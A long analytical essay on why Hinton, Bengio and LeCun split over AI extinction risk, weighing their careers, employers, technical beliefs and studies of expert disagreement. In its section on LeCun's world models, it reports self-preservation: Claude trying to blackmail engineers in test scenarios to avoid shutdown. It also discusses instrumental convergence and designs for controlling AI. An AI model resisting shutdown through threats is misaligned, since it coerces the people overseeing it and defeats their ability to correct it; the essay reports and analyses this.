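Timing is a bigger problem, because a lifelong trait cannot by itself explain a change of mind. In the Nobel interview, Hinton says he wishes he had worried about the existential threat sooner, and notes that Alan Turing had implied in the early 1950s that machines smarter than people would be the end of us. This minority view was available to any independent-minded researcher, but Hinton did not adopt it for most of his career. In 2016, four years after his vindication, he compared AI to a backhoe, saying that a mechanical digger can knock your head off but it would be silly not to build one. His independence may explain why he was willing to speak once he became alarmed, but something else must have alarmed him.

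### How to tell selection from learning

If exclusion from the mainstream merely selected for independent-minded people, these researchers should have been unusually ready to dissent before 2012 and no more so afterwards. If being proved right taught them to dissent, they should have become readier to do so after 2012. Testing this would require counting each researcher's public disagreements with majority views before and after that year, leaving out disputes about neural networks themselves. The count should rely on papers, letters and recorded talks from the time rather than later recollections.

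Age and fame might make anyone bolder, so the test still needs a comparison group of equally eminent colleagues who were never outsiders. Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the vindicated outsiders' rates of dissent before and after 2012, and let *C*₁ and *C*₂ be those of the comparison group. Then

effect of vindication = (*V*₂ − *V*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁)

Suppose the outsiders dissent on 30% of questions both before and after vindication, and the comparison group on 10%. The outsiders are three times as likely to dissent, but the effect of vindication is zero, and selection could account for the whole gap. If the outsiders instead go from 10% to 30% while the comparison group stays at 10%, the effect is 20 percentage points, which selection cannot explain.

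Nobody has made this count for the three laureates. Hinton's known history looks more like the first pattern, since he defied his supervisor in the 1970s and his collaborators in the 1980s. Bengio fits neither pattern well on AI risk, because he accepted his field's reassurances for about ten years after 2012.

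## The case that standing and freedom from an employer explain who speaks out

When Hinton began warning the public about AI, he was 75, held the Turing Award and had just left Google. A young engineer at Google with the same worries would have risked far more by voicing them. Perhaps people speak out when they have little to lose, and neither the laureates' characters nor what they learned from being proved right in 2012 matters much.

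In the rule that a researcher dissents when *ax* − *by* > *c*, *c* is what the researcher would lose by dissenting. On this explanation, *c* depends on what they have at stake now, such as a job or colleagues' respect, and not on how much ridicule they have survived. Vindication could still matter, because it brought the three men prizes and offers of work. But a researcher who reached the same position without being an outsider should be just as free to dissent.

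### Credit with colleagues

In *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, the social psychologist Hollander (1958) asked why leaders seem to follow their group's norms closely and yet are able to change them. He proposed that they conform first and change the norms later. A newcomer who meets the group's expectations and is good at its work builds up the group's good opinion, which Hollander called idiosyncrasy credit. The more credit a person has, the further they can depart from what the group expects before the others punish them. Each departure uses up some credit, and when it runs out, the others push the person out or stop regarding them as a member.

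Competence at the group's main task adds to a member's credit, and status in the wider world can too. Hollander thought that a high-status member loses less credit than a marginal one for the same deviation. He also held that people have separate credit in each group they belong to, so a Turing Award might give a researcher a good deal of freedom among computer scientists but much less with an employer.

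Hollander's 1958 paper is purely theoretical. In 1960 he tested part of the idea with small problem-solving groups, each with a planted participant who was usually right but broke the group's agreed procedures. The groups followed the planted participant's suggestions more readily if he had kept to the procedures at first.

Later experiments compared elected leaders with appointed ones. In one, described in Hollander's *Leadership Dynamics* (1978), leaders could accept or reject their groups' recommendations about urban problems. Elected leaders rejected about 50% more recommendations than appointed leaders did, and their replies suggested that they felt freer to disagree. A scientific prize, like an election, expresses a group's public approval. But a laureate who warns about AI can only argue, and lacks the power to decide that these leaders had.

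Credit is also easy to lose. In another experiment, four-man groups worked on a defence for a student accused of cheating, and a spokesman presented it to an outside authority. Members were more likely to reject an elected spokesman than an appointed one if he had seemed incompetent from the start or failed to get a good result. Hollander adds that a leader who takes an unusual course is more likely to be blamed if it goes badly. A laureate who publicly overstates or understates AI risk may therefore lose more credit than a colleague who kept quiet.

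People also seem to tolerate dissent better from someone they think is loyal. *Contemporary Trends in the Analysis of Leadership Processes* (Hollander and Julian, 1968) cites a study of 72 men who spent twelve months together in the Antarctic. Those the men liked most as leaders had similar qualities to those they liked most as followers, but the men saw the leaders as more committed to the group. This is a correlation from one very unusual setting. If it holds for scientists, people should tolerate Hinton's dissent better because he never disowned his field. TRT World reports that in May 2023 he said he had made no bad decisions in pursuing his research.

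### Why people in the middle conform

Hollander's theory doesn't easily explain why anyone without credit would dissent, yet the laureates did so for decades. The sociologists Damon Phillips and Ezra Zuckerman (2001) offer an explanation in their work on middle-status conformity, the idea that people at the top and bottom of a hierarchy deviate while those in between conform. They trace the idea to earlier psychologists, who found that people conform most when they value their membership of a group but feel insecure in it. People at the top feel secure, and people at the bottom have little to gain from conforming because they don't expect to rise.

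The social cost of dissent can be written as

*c* = *vq*

where *v* is the value a person places on belonging and *q* is the chance that dissent will cost them their place. With invented numbers, someone at the top might have *v* = 10 and *q* = 0.05, which gives a cost of 0.5. Someone in the middle with *v* = 6 and *q* = 0.5 faces a cost of 3. At the bottom, *q* might be as high as 0.8, but if *v* is only 1, the cost is 0.8. The person in the middle has the most to fear, even though the person at the bottom is far more likely to lose their place.

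Phillips and Zuckerman tested the idea in two markets (Stanford GSB, 2001). The first was stock analysis. An analyst who recommends selling a company's stock can lose the goodwill of its managers, who supply much of the information for forecasts, and the analyst's bank can lose the company's business. In 1996 fewer than 5% of recommendations were to sell, and the highest- and lowest-ranked analysts were the most likely to make them. The second market was legal services in Silicon Valley, where family law has less prestige than corporate law. Among 516 firms over the 50 years to 1996, those at the top and bottom of the hierarchy were the most willing to offer family law.

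The pattern is impressive because it appears in two such different professions, with real money at stake. But nobody assigned the ranks at random. Some analysts may have reached the top by making unpopular calls that came true, and that success could explain their boldness just as well as their rank does.

The pattern fits the broad outline of the laureates' careers. As outsiders they had little standing in mainstream AI to lose, and Hinton and Bengio were at the top of the field when they gave their warnings. It fits the years in between less well. Hinton and LeCun had joined Google and Facebook by the end of 2013, so they didn't spend long in the middle, and neither used his new security to warn about existential risk during the rest of that decade.

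### Disloyalty to an employer

High status protects some kinds of deviation better than others. Phillips, Turco and Zuckerman, in *Betrayal as Market Barrier*, studied Boston's legal market, where elite corporate firms often take on family law but avoid representing injured people who sue. Both kinds of work have low status, but a firm that represents injured people appears to side against its own corporate clients, who strongly disapprove.

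A scientist at an AI company who says that AI could kill everyone is in a similar position. Colleagues may put up with the opinion as an eccentricity, while the employer sees it as an attack on the business. The cost then has two parts:

*c* = *vq* + *e*

where *e* is what the scientist could lose by angering the employer. Prestige among researchers lowers *q* but may do little to *e*. If *e* is large, even a laureate should speak more frankly after leaving.

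Hinton retired from Google because he wanted to speak more freely, according to an Associated Press report that Fortune carried in May 2023. He told MIT Technology Review that he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about how it affected Google's business, and couldn't do so while the company was paying him. He denied leaving to criticise Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. So even with a Turing Award, he thought that working for Google limited what he could say.

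This is good evidence that employment affected Hinton's speech, but it doesn't explain his alarm. He had only recently changed his mind about how well AI systems can reason, so for most of his decade at Google he had no warning about extinction that the company could have suppressed.

His departure is also an imperfect test. He told MIT Technology Review that he was getting too old for detailed technical work, so the job was probably worth less to him than to a 45-year-old. He also left because he already wanted to speak, so it is hard to tell how much he would have said if he had stayed.

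Bengio is a useful comparison because he is the only one of the three who never took a job with a technology giant. He had some commercial ties through Element AI, a Montreal company he co-founded and the software firm ServiceNow later bought, but he kept his university post. If employers were the main obstacle to speaking out, he should have warned about existential risk years before Hinton.

Bengio did speak for years about nearer dangers, including job losses, automated weapons and biased data. But he changed his mind about existential risk only after ChatGPT appeared, and his freedom to speak about it made little difference before then because he was not yet alarmed. In March 2023 he joined a public call for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and Hinton left Google a few weeks later. Bengio, a professor, and Hinton, a Google employee, became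 alarmed at about the same time, as one would expect if both were reacting to the same technology.

### LeCun after Meta

LeCun's departure from Meta is a better test than Hinton's because he left over research, for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Meta, then called Facebook, hired him in 2013 to build its AI research laboratory. *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025) reports that he confirmed his departure on November 18, 2025. According to eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta's Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* (2026), he said that Meta had to catch up with the rest of the industry on large language models, which did not interest him. He told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that he could do his own work "faster, cheaper, and better" elsewhere.

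If he had privately feared extinction and Meta had kept him quiet, some sign of that fear should have appeared after he left. He was still dismissing the danger in October 2026, eleven months later. He did become more outspoken about other things. In a New York Times article reprinted by DT Next as *An AI pioneer warns the tech 'herd' is marching*, he complains of a "herd effect" in Silicon Valley and says the whole industry has been "LLM-pilled".

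A rough calculation shows how much his consistency should count. Suppose that we start with a 30% chance that Meta's interests, rather than his own judgement, were behind his reassurances. If they were, suppose there is a 20% chance that he would still be offering the same reassurances a year after leaving. If he was sincere, the chance is 95%. Then

probability of company influence = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.08

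So his statements since leaving would cut the probability from 30% to about 8%.

LeCun still had a financial interest in AI after leaving Meta, because he founded AMI Labs. The company is trying to build world models, systems that learn to predict how the physical world will change after an action. In December 2025 it was trying to raise €500 million. By March 2026 it had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, with LeCun as executive chairman. Meta isn't an investor, though the two companies have discussed a partnership.

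A founder in that position has an obvious reason not to tell people that advanced AI might kill them. If his new stake makes him 80% likely to keep up an insincere reassurance, instead of 20%, the same calculation lowers the probability of company influence only from 30% to 27%, so his statements since leaving would be almost no evidence against it.

The true figure is probably between those two, because LeCun's new interests differ from his old ones. Much of the current alarm is about large language models, which his company, AMI Labs, hopes to replace. He could help the company by saying that its competitors' systems are likely to escape human control. Yet he played down the Hugging Face break-in instead of using it against OpenAI.

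LeCun's views on open source also suggest that he is sincere. While he was at Meta, the company released its models for anyone to use. He argued that this was the safest policy because no single company would control the technology and anyone could use it to find and counter risks. That argument suited Meta very well. Meta now appears to be moving away from open release, but LeCun still supports it and calls the industry's retreat from it "a disaster".

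LeCun publicly dismissed large language models while Meta was spending heavily on them. Hollander's theory would explain why Meta tolerated this from someone so eminent. His public criticism makes it less likely that he was afraid to express his real opinions, though warning about extinction would have been more disloyal than disputing research methods.

### The removal of Timnit Gebru

An earlier dispute at Google raises the question of why Hinton didn't use his standing sooner. In December 2020 the company forced out Timnit Gebru, who led its AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, after a disagreement over a paper on the harms of large language models. Google maintained that she had resigned. Mitchell lost her job in the aftermath.

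When Hinton left in 2023, Mitchell said she was upset that he hadn't spoken out during his decade in a position of power, especially after Gebru's removal. She called it a "privilege" that he could worry about something further off instead of discrimination and hate speech, which were already hurting people.

Hinton had won the Turing Award more than a year before Gebru was forced out, so he already had plenty of credit. Hollander allowed that people with a great deal of credit may never use it. Hinton's silence is therefore compatible with the theory, but for the same reason we can't use the theory to predict who will speak.

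He gave his answer in a CNN interview the same week. He said that Gebru and her colleagues had different concerns from his, and that theirs were less serious for human existence than AI becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. That explains why he had not taken up their cause, but not why he hadn't publicly defended a colleague's freedom to publish, which seems a fair question to ask of someone who left the same company to speak freely.

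Gebru and Mitchell are a problem for the view that what people stand to lose determines who dissents. They led a team, which put them somewhere in the middle of Google's hierarchy, and they had a lot to lose. Both spoke up anyway and lost their jobs. The risk may explain why few people in their position speak up, but something else must explain why some do.

### Accusations about money

LeCun and Hinton have each suggested that the other side's message is convenient for AI companies. In autumn 2023, LeCun accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would protect their own businesses. He said that Hinton and Bengio were inadvertently helping them. Andrew Ng made a similar argument about big technology companies, and Hinton replied that it didn't fit his own case, because he had left Google so that he could talk about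 the existential threat.

That is a good defence of Hinton but not of the executives, who were LeCun's main targets. Hinton's investments make the accusation against him look even weaker. He had put money into Cohere, which builds language models. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, helped invent the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, and considers talk of an extinction-level event unproductive. In May 2023, Hinton said he would keep the investment because language models have many helpful uses, for example in medicine. The strict regulation he wants could reduce the investment's value.

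Hinton himself accuses companies of profiting from reassuring the public about AI. He told CBS News in April 2025 that the big companies were lobbying for less regulation when there was hardly any to begin with. Later that year he said on a podcast that many people at these companies were playing down the risk in public.

Both men could be right, since AI companies don't all have the same interests. Expensive safety rules might help a leading laboratory, as LeCun fears, but a chipmaker or a new company would usually do better without them. Executives' public statements roughly follow this division. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei talk about grave dangers, while Gomez and Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismiss them. Nvidia has also invested in AMI Labs, although LeCun held his views on extinction long before it did.

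Still, having an interest in saying something doesn't show that a person says it for that reason. Executives may have chosen their companies because of what they already believed about AI. Separating the two explanations would require comparing what many researchers said about AI risk before and after they moved between companies and universities. The researchers would need to have moved for reasons unrelated to AI risk, as LeCun did. Otherwise the comparison would mostly pick up people who left because they were already alarmed.

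## The case that technical beliefs explain the split

A researcher's past, temperament and job can make them readier to speak, but don't determine what they will say. In the rule *ax* − *by* > *c*, these factors don't explain *x*, the evidence as the researcher sees it. The three laureates disagree about what neural networks can do and whether people can control them. Those technical beliefs may explain which side each man took, in which case his past explains at most how boldly he argues for it.

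LeCun attributes the split to technical beliefs. In TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that Hinton thinks language models are smarter than LeCun believes they are, and is more hopeful that they could lead to human-level AI. Asked whether having been right about neural networks gave him more conviction in his current controversial opinions, LeCun replied that he had always been somewhat opinionated and "not afraid of speaking", attributing his outspokenness to his character rather than to having been right.

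### Hinton on copying and understanding

Hinton's argument starts from a difference between brains and computers. A brain's knowledge depends on the quirks of its own cells, so nobody can copy it into another brain. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, calls this kind of computation mortal, because the knowledge dies with the hardware. A pupil can learn only by imitating what a teacher says and does, which is slow.

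A digital network, by contrast, can run as many identical copies on different machines. Suppose that *n* copies start with the same connection strengths *w*, and that each works out from its own data a change Δ*w*ᵢ. They can pool what they have learned if they all adopt

new *w* = *w* + (Δ*w*₁ + Δ*w*₂ + … + Δ*w*ₙ) / *n*

Each copy then benefits from data it never saw. Human speech conveys information far more slowly, at 39 bits per second according to Bengio, who has adopted this argument. Raw bits are a crude measure of knowledge, but at that rate, reading out a trillion connection strengths of 16 bits each would take about 13,000 years.

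CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture* quotes Hinton as saying he had "always believed" that making AI more like the brain would make it smarter, until he realised that digital systems had something much better. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* traces his alarm in 2023 to this advantage and the rapid progress of language models.

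Hinton thinks language models understand language in much the same way as people do. If they only repeated patterns in their training text, their fast sharing would matter less. In his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he describes them as descendants of a tiny model whose learned features people could inspect. He calls today's language models the best model anyone has of how people understand language.

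All this explains how AI could come to know more than people, but explaining why it would act against them takes a further premise about its goals. AI safety researchers often rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that a system pursuing almost any goal has reason to seek certain other things as means to that goal, such as its own survival.

### Bengio on the missing piece

Bengio had spent almost a decade trying to give neural networks deliberate reasoning, which psychologists call system 2 and which he considered the main thing they lacked. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, he saw clear progress on it, probably from more computing power and more or better training rather than any fundamental change in design. He had also been working for over two years on a new training method that might close the rest of the gap. If language was largely solved and he hoped to remove the remaining obstacle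 himself, he could no longer believe that human-level AI was many decades away.

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio says he previously estimated that superhuman AI was 20 to 100 years away, and now estimates 5 to 20 years with 95% confidence. He gives the new range 90% confidence in his essay on the psychology of AI researchers, so neither percentage should carry much weight.

The FAQ also breaks the risk from AI that acts against human interests into four probabilities, all assuming no relevant new regulation. *A* is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford. If they do, *B* is the chance that someone deliberately gives it a catastrophic goal, and *C* is the chance that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. *D* is the chance that existing defences protect us anyway. Then

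risk of catastrophe ≈ *A* × [1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)] × (1 − *D*)

The term in square brackets is the chance of misuse, an accident or both, assuming the two are independent. Suppose one person puts *A*, *B* and *C* at 0.5 and *D* at 0.8. The risk is then 7.5%. If another person also puts *B* at 0.5 but puts *A* and *C* at 0.1 and *D* at 0.98, the risk is 0.11%, nearly seventy times lower, even though the two may agree about human wickedness and about how bad a catastrophe would be.

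Bengio grants that fundamental pieces are still missing, but says his concern does not assume that bigger versions of current systems will be enough. He worries that one of the many research projects now under way will supply those pieces before anyone knows how to control the result, so proving that language models are a dead end would not answer his concern.

### LeCun's world models

In a 2026 conversation with James Manyika of Google, published in the journal *Daedalus*, LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He disagrees with the other two about which methods will achieve this, how soon, and whether people will stay in charge.

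LeCun's main technical objection is that the way language models predict text does not carry over to video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable. LeCun wants networks to learn an abstract description that leaves out what they cannot predict, much as a physicist describes a gas by its pressure and temperature and ignores the individual molecules.

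His design for this is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder *E* turns an observation *x* into an abstract description, and a predictor *F* uses that description and a proposed action *a* to predict the next one. In simplified form, training tries to reduce the error

‖*F*(*E*(*x*ₜ), *a*ₜ) − *E*(*x*ₜ₊₁)‖²

An encoder that described everything the same way would bring this error to zero and learn nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and preventing it is the hard part. So training must also make the encoder keep as much information about the world as it can.

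A system with a world model of this kind can plan by trying out sequences of actions in the model and choosing one that reaches its goal. LeCun says that a pure language model does no such search, because it just produces one word after another. Some newer systems generate many answers and use a second network to choose the best, which he considers a very primitive form of search. He also thinks that training on answers written or rated by experts can't cover every question, so a system that seemed brilliant will suddenly look stupid on a question its trainers missed.

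LeCun's confidence about control rests on the same approach. He told TIME that engineers could hard-wire objectives into a system so that it could not produce an output that broke its guardrails. For a system that plans with a world model, one can write the idea as

choose actions that minimise *C*(*s*_T), subject to *g*(*s*ₜ) ≤ 0 at every step *t*

where *s*ₜ is the predicted state of the world, *C* measures how far the final state is from the goal, and *g* is positive whenever a state breaks a safety rule. The limits apply to predicted states. If the world model wrongly predicts that an action is harmless, the system can take it without breaking any rule.

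People also have to write *g*. LeCun says this is easier than others claim, because it is somewhat like designing laws for people. Bengio uses the same comparison as a warning, since corporations regularly find loopholes in laws.

LeCun denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He says orangutans are clever but not social, and have no desire to rule anyone. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks ambition comes with intelligence, but it doesn't address the argument from instrumental convergence, in which a system resists being switched off only because it could not then finish its task. In some test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude has tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. LeCun would presumably say that his guardrails would prevent this, so the disagreement comes back to whether they would work.

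He compares the problem to making jet airliners safe, which took decades of careful engineering. TIME added an editor's note that thousands of passengers died along the way. Engineers could learn from each crash because plenty of people were still alive to investigate it, but Hinton and Bengio fear that might not be true after a failure of superhuman AI.

### What language models could do by late 2026

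LeCun has become harsher about language models as they have improved. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience in April that the models are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He said that almost no current AI agent can predict the outcome of its own actions, and that this might make such agents dangerous. He thought that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path toward human-level intelligence.

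The clearest evidence against him comes from AI's performance on long tasks. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the longest software tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of a human expert's work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the record on April 20 as 1.5 hours. On May 8 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, with an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts on the institute's forecasting panel had expected the record to reach about 3.4 hours by the end of the year. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

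Long programming tasks require a system to divide up the work and change course after mistakes, and it is hard to see how it could do this without planning in some sense. LeCun can reply that these agents are no longer pure language models. He also notes that computers can run programs and check proofs, so the crude method of generating many answers and keeping the good ones works unusually well in programming and mathematics. His claim about the physical world is therefore easier to defend than a flat claim that language models can't plan.

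However, an AI system can be dangerous without a body. Bengio argues that it could do great harm by manipulating people or paying them to act for it. The Hugging Face break-in took place entirely on computers.

LeCun's timing is less unusual than his language suggests. The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened. Hinton is at the earlier end. NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026) reports that in November he recalled having said AI could pass human intelligence within ten years. He was worried because the researcher Paul Christiano had just said in Toronto that the risk of losing control within three years was high.

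If LeCun is right that language models won't reach human level, that gives people more time but doesn't make the eventual machines safe. A world model that can plan, like those his company is trying to build, is closer to what Bengio fears than a chatbot is. LeCun expects AI to work like a staff of research assistants, perhaps smarter than the scientists who direct them, and says "we will still be their boss". That expectation depends on his beliefs about control, not on the limits of language models. If he is wrong and language models do reach human level, his safety proposal may not help, because he designed it for a different kind of system.

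### Bengio's more hopeful year

Bengio's views on control have since moved closer to LeCun's. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. Three years earlier he had felt desperate because he had no idea how to solve the problem, but his work at LawZero has made him very confident that people can build AI without hidden goals.

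Bengio calls his design Scientist AI. Companies mostly train their systems to be helpful or to get things done, and he thinks a system that pursues outcomes can learn to mislead people or resist shutdown. The core of a Scientist AI would only make honest, probabilistic predictions about how the world works, without having goals or trying to please anyone. Engineers could then use it to check the actions of other AI systems, or build more capable systems on top of it.

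Both laureates now think the right design could make advanced AI safe. LeCun would give the system objectives and limit how it pursues them, whereas Bengio wants a trusted core with no objectives. Bengio also doubts that companies will choose the safe design, because they can make money faster with agents, and he fears that even a safe system could become a "tool of domination". These concerns explain how he could grow more hopeful about the engineering in January and still urge researchers to leave the leading companies in October.

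If technical beliefs drive his alarm, his mood should change when those beliefs do. It did, even though his past as an outsider stayed the same.

### Studies of expert disagreement

Research on larger groups also suggests that beliefs about machines matter more than values, though it is less clear which beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a project in which 22 participants, eleven worried about AI and eleven sceptical, worked together to find out what would settle their disagreement. They spent eight weeks in spring 2023 reading and arguing. The median worried participant's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

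Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would by then outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, and the worried group gave an 88% chance. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. They also differed on how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

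This resembles the dispute between LeCun and the other two, all three of whom also agree about where AI is heading. But nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, and only two were experts in the subject. All the worried participants were experts whom the study's funder and the effective altruism community had recommended. The study therefore does little to explain why two equally expert computer scientists would disagree.

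It also found that the groups disagreed about more than near-term technical questions. One of the best tests participants could devise was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the worried group pointed out that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct.

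Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, about 10% of those he emailed, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Their answers formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expected advanced AI to become an agent with a drive to preserve itself. Only 27% agreed that existing methods could produce artificial general intelligence, so LeCun's doubt about those methods was common among respondents. But 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

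Field suggests that some sceptics don't know the safety literature. Only 21% of his respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. Much of that correlation may come from safety researchers, who know the terms and chose their field partly because they were worried. Ignorance is also a poor explanation of LeCun's scepticism, since he has argued about these risks in public for years. Field then gave his respondents a short article to read, in most cases a warning about dangerous technology, and their opinions hardly changed.

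A newer study, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into separate premises. It then compared optimists with pessimists on existential risk to find where their reasoning split. About 40% of the basic disagreements concerned causes and 26% concerned forecasts, but only 11% concerned values. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether AI is something its makers design and control or something whose behaviour emerges in ways they can't foresee.

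For example, Koçak and colleagues contrast LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superhuman AI is impossible. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good systems countering bad ones, while Yampolskiy thinks there may be no second chance. But Koçak and colleagues studied only what people said, and people's stated reasons may not be what convinced them.

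A better test is to change one belief and see whether the same person's estimate changes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) did something close to this in May and June. Its experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median estimate was 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly.

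So beliefs about speed matter a great deal, but a fivefold difference is small compared with the more than 160-fold gap between the two groups in the 2023 collaboration. The comparison is rough because the studies used different people and different definitions of catastrophe, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from beliefs about control and recovery, on which LeCun differs most from the other two.

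### Loyalty to a research programme

A sceptic might object that technical beliefs depend partly on biography. LeCun had worked for at least ten years on predicting video before language models became successful. He had also long promoted self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting parts of its data, but he did not expect it to succeed most in language, which didn't particularly interest him. He now considers language models a dead end and thinks progress will come from something close to what he was already doing.

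Bengio's history fits this pattern too. While he was working on deliberate reasoning, he thought it was the missing piece, and he became hopeful about safety once he had his own safety project. He told Goldman that people don't let themselves have thoughts that threaten their self-image, and that this had been true of his own AI research. His old belief that human-level AI was far away may have lasted partly because it was comfortable.

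Scientists in general hold on to their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on researchers who had worked with a rival to test their competing ideas. About 34% said that they or their rival had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. People who agree to such a project are probably more open-minded than most.

Hinton's change of mind is the best evidence against the objection. He gave up the belief that AI should become more like the brain, although loyalty to his own work, much of which that belief had guided, should have made him defend it. Bengio also changed his mind in a way that made his life's work look worse. Hinton's claim about understanding may flatter his own early language research, but that wouldn't explain why he finds the result frightening.

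Loyalty to neural networks in general can't explain the split either, because all three men share it. The loyalty would have to be to something narrower, and that would explain LeCun's low opinion of language models much better than his lack of fear. He could have said that language models are harmless but that his own world models will be dangerous once they work. Instead, he trusts that the approach he is developing is safe, as Bengio does with Scientist AI. Engineers with no stake in either design could better judge whether that confidence is justified.

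## How excluded neural network researchers really were, and how the three careers differed

Any explanation based on the laureates' past assumes that their pasts were similar. AI researchers turned against neural networks around 1969, returned to them in 1986, turned away again in the mid-1990s and came back in 2012 with the ImageNet result. The usual account omits the middle two changes and describes a few believers carrying on alone from 1969 until ImageNet proved them right. When opinion first turned, Hinton was an undergraduate, and LeCun and Bengio were children.

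### What Minsky and Papert proved

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognise letters and shapes. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who worked on symbolic AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set out in the early 1960s to show what such a machine could not do. They published their results in the 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

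People usually illustrate their argument with the exclusive-or function, which equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A perceptron with a single layer of adjustable connections outputs 1 when

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *θ*

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the inputs, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the connection strengths and *θ* is a threshold. To compute exclusive-or, it has to output 1 when only one input is on, and 0 when neither or both are. That requires

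*w*₁ > *θ*, *w*₂ > *θ*, 0 ≤ *θ* and *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*

Adding the first two conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least *θ*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *θ*. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of connection strengths works, however long the machine trains.

A network with an extra layer does not have this difficulty. One middle unit can turn on when at least one input is on, and another when both are. The output unit then turns on if the first middle unit is on and the second is off. But in 1969 nobody had a good way to train the middle layer's connection strengths, and Minsky and Papert offered only their intuition that deeper networks would be no better.

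Many researchers nevertheless took the book as proof that the whole approach was finished. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, traced how this happened, using documents and interviews with 42 people, including Minsky, Papert and some of the first neural network researchers, but none of the three laureates. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that this reading became the official one because symbolic AI was then establishing itself, with its own funding and authorities. Papert (1988) agreed that the book had shown much less than people thought, and complained that the standard history had cast him in something like a fairy tale.

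Olazaran holds as a matter of principle that scientists settle what counts as technically superior during a dispute, so superiority can't explain who wins it. Whether or not he is right, a proof about one-layer networks doesn't apply to two-layer networks. But his history also includes technical reasons for the collapse. The main neural network projects were in trouble by the mid-1960s, several years before the book came out, because single-layer machines had reached their limits and nobody could train deeper ones. Digital computers were also improving fast, and they suited symbolic programs better than neural networks.

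The winners also had most of the money. Olazaran reports that the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, supplied about 75% of American funding for AI between 1964 and 1974. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) cites the same page of an earlier history that Olazaran cites, but for a different claim, that a small group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI money from the agency and the Air Force. On either reading, a researcher outside that group had few other places to apply for funding.

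Of the three laureates, only Hinton worked through this period, beginning as a graduate student at Edinburgh in 1972. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, quotes him as saying that very few people at good universities worked on neural networks, and that you couldn't do it at MIT, Berkeley or Stanford. This is a little too strong, since Stephen Grossberg worked on them as a professor at MIT from 1967 to 1975, though he described "political hostility" from Minsky and Papert. Bernard Widrow, who had built some of the first neural networks, stayed at Stanford by applying his methods to signal processing. So a researcher could keep a job but would find it hard to get AI researchers to listen. Hinton told WNYC Studios that people saw neural networks and AI as "opposing camps".

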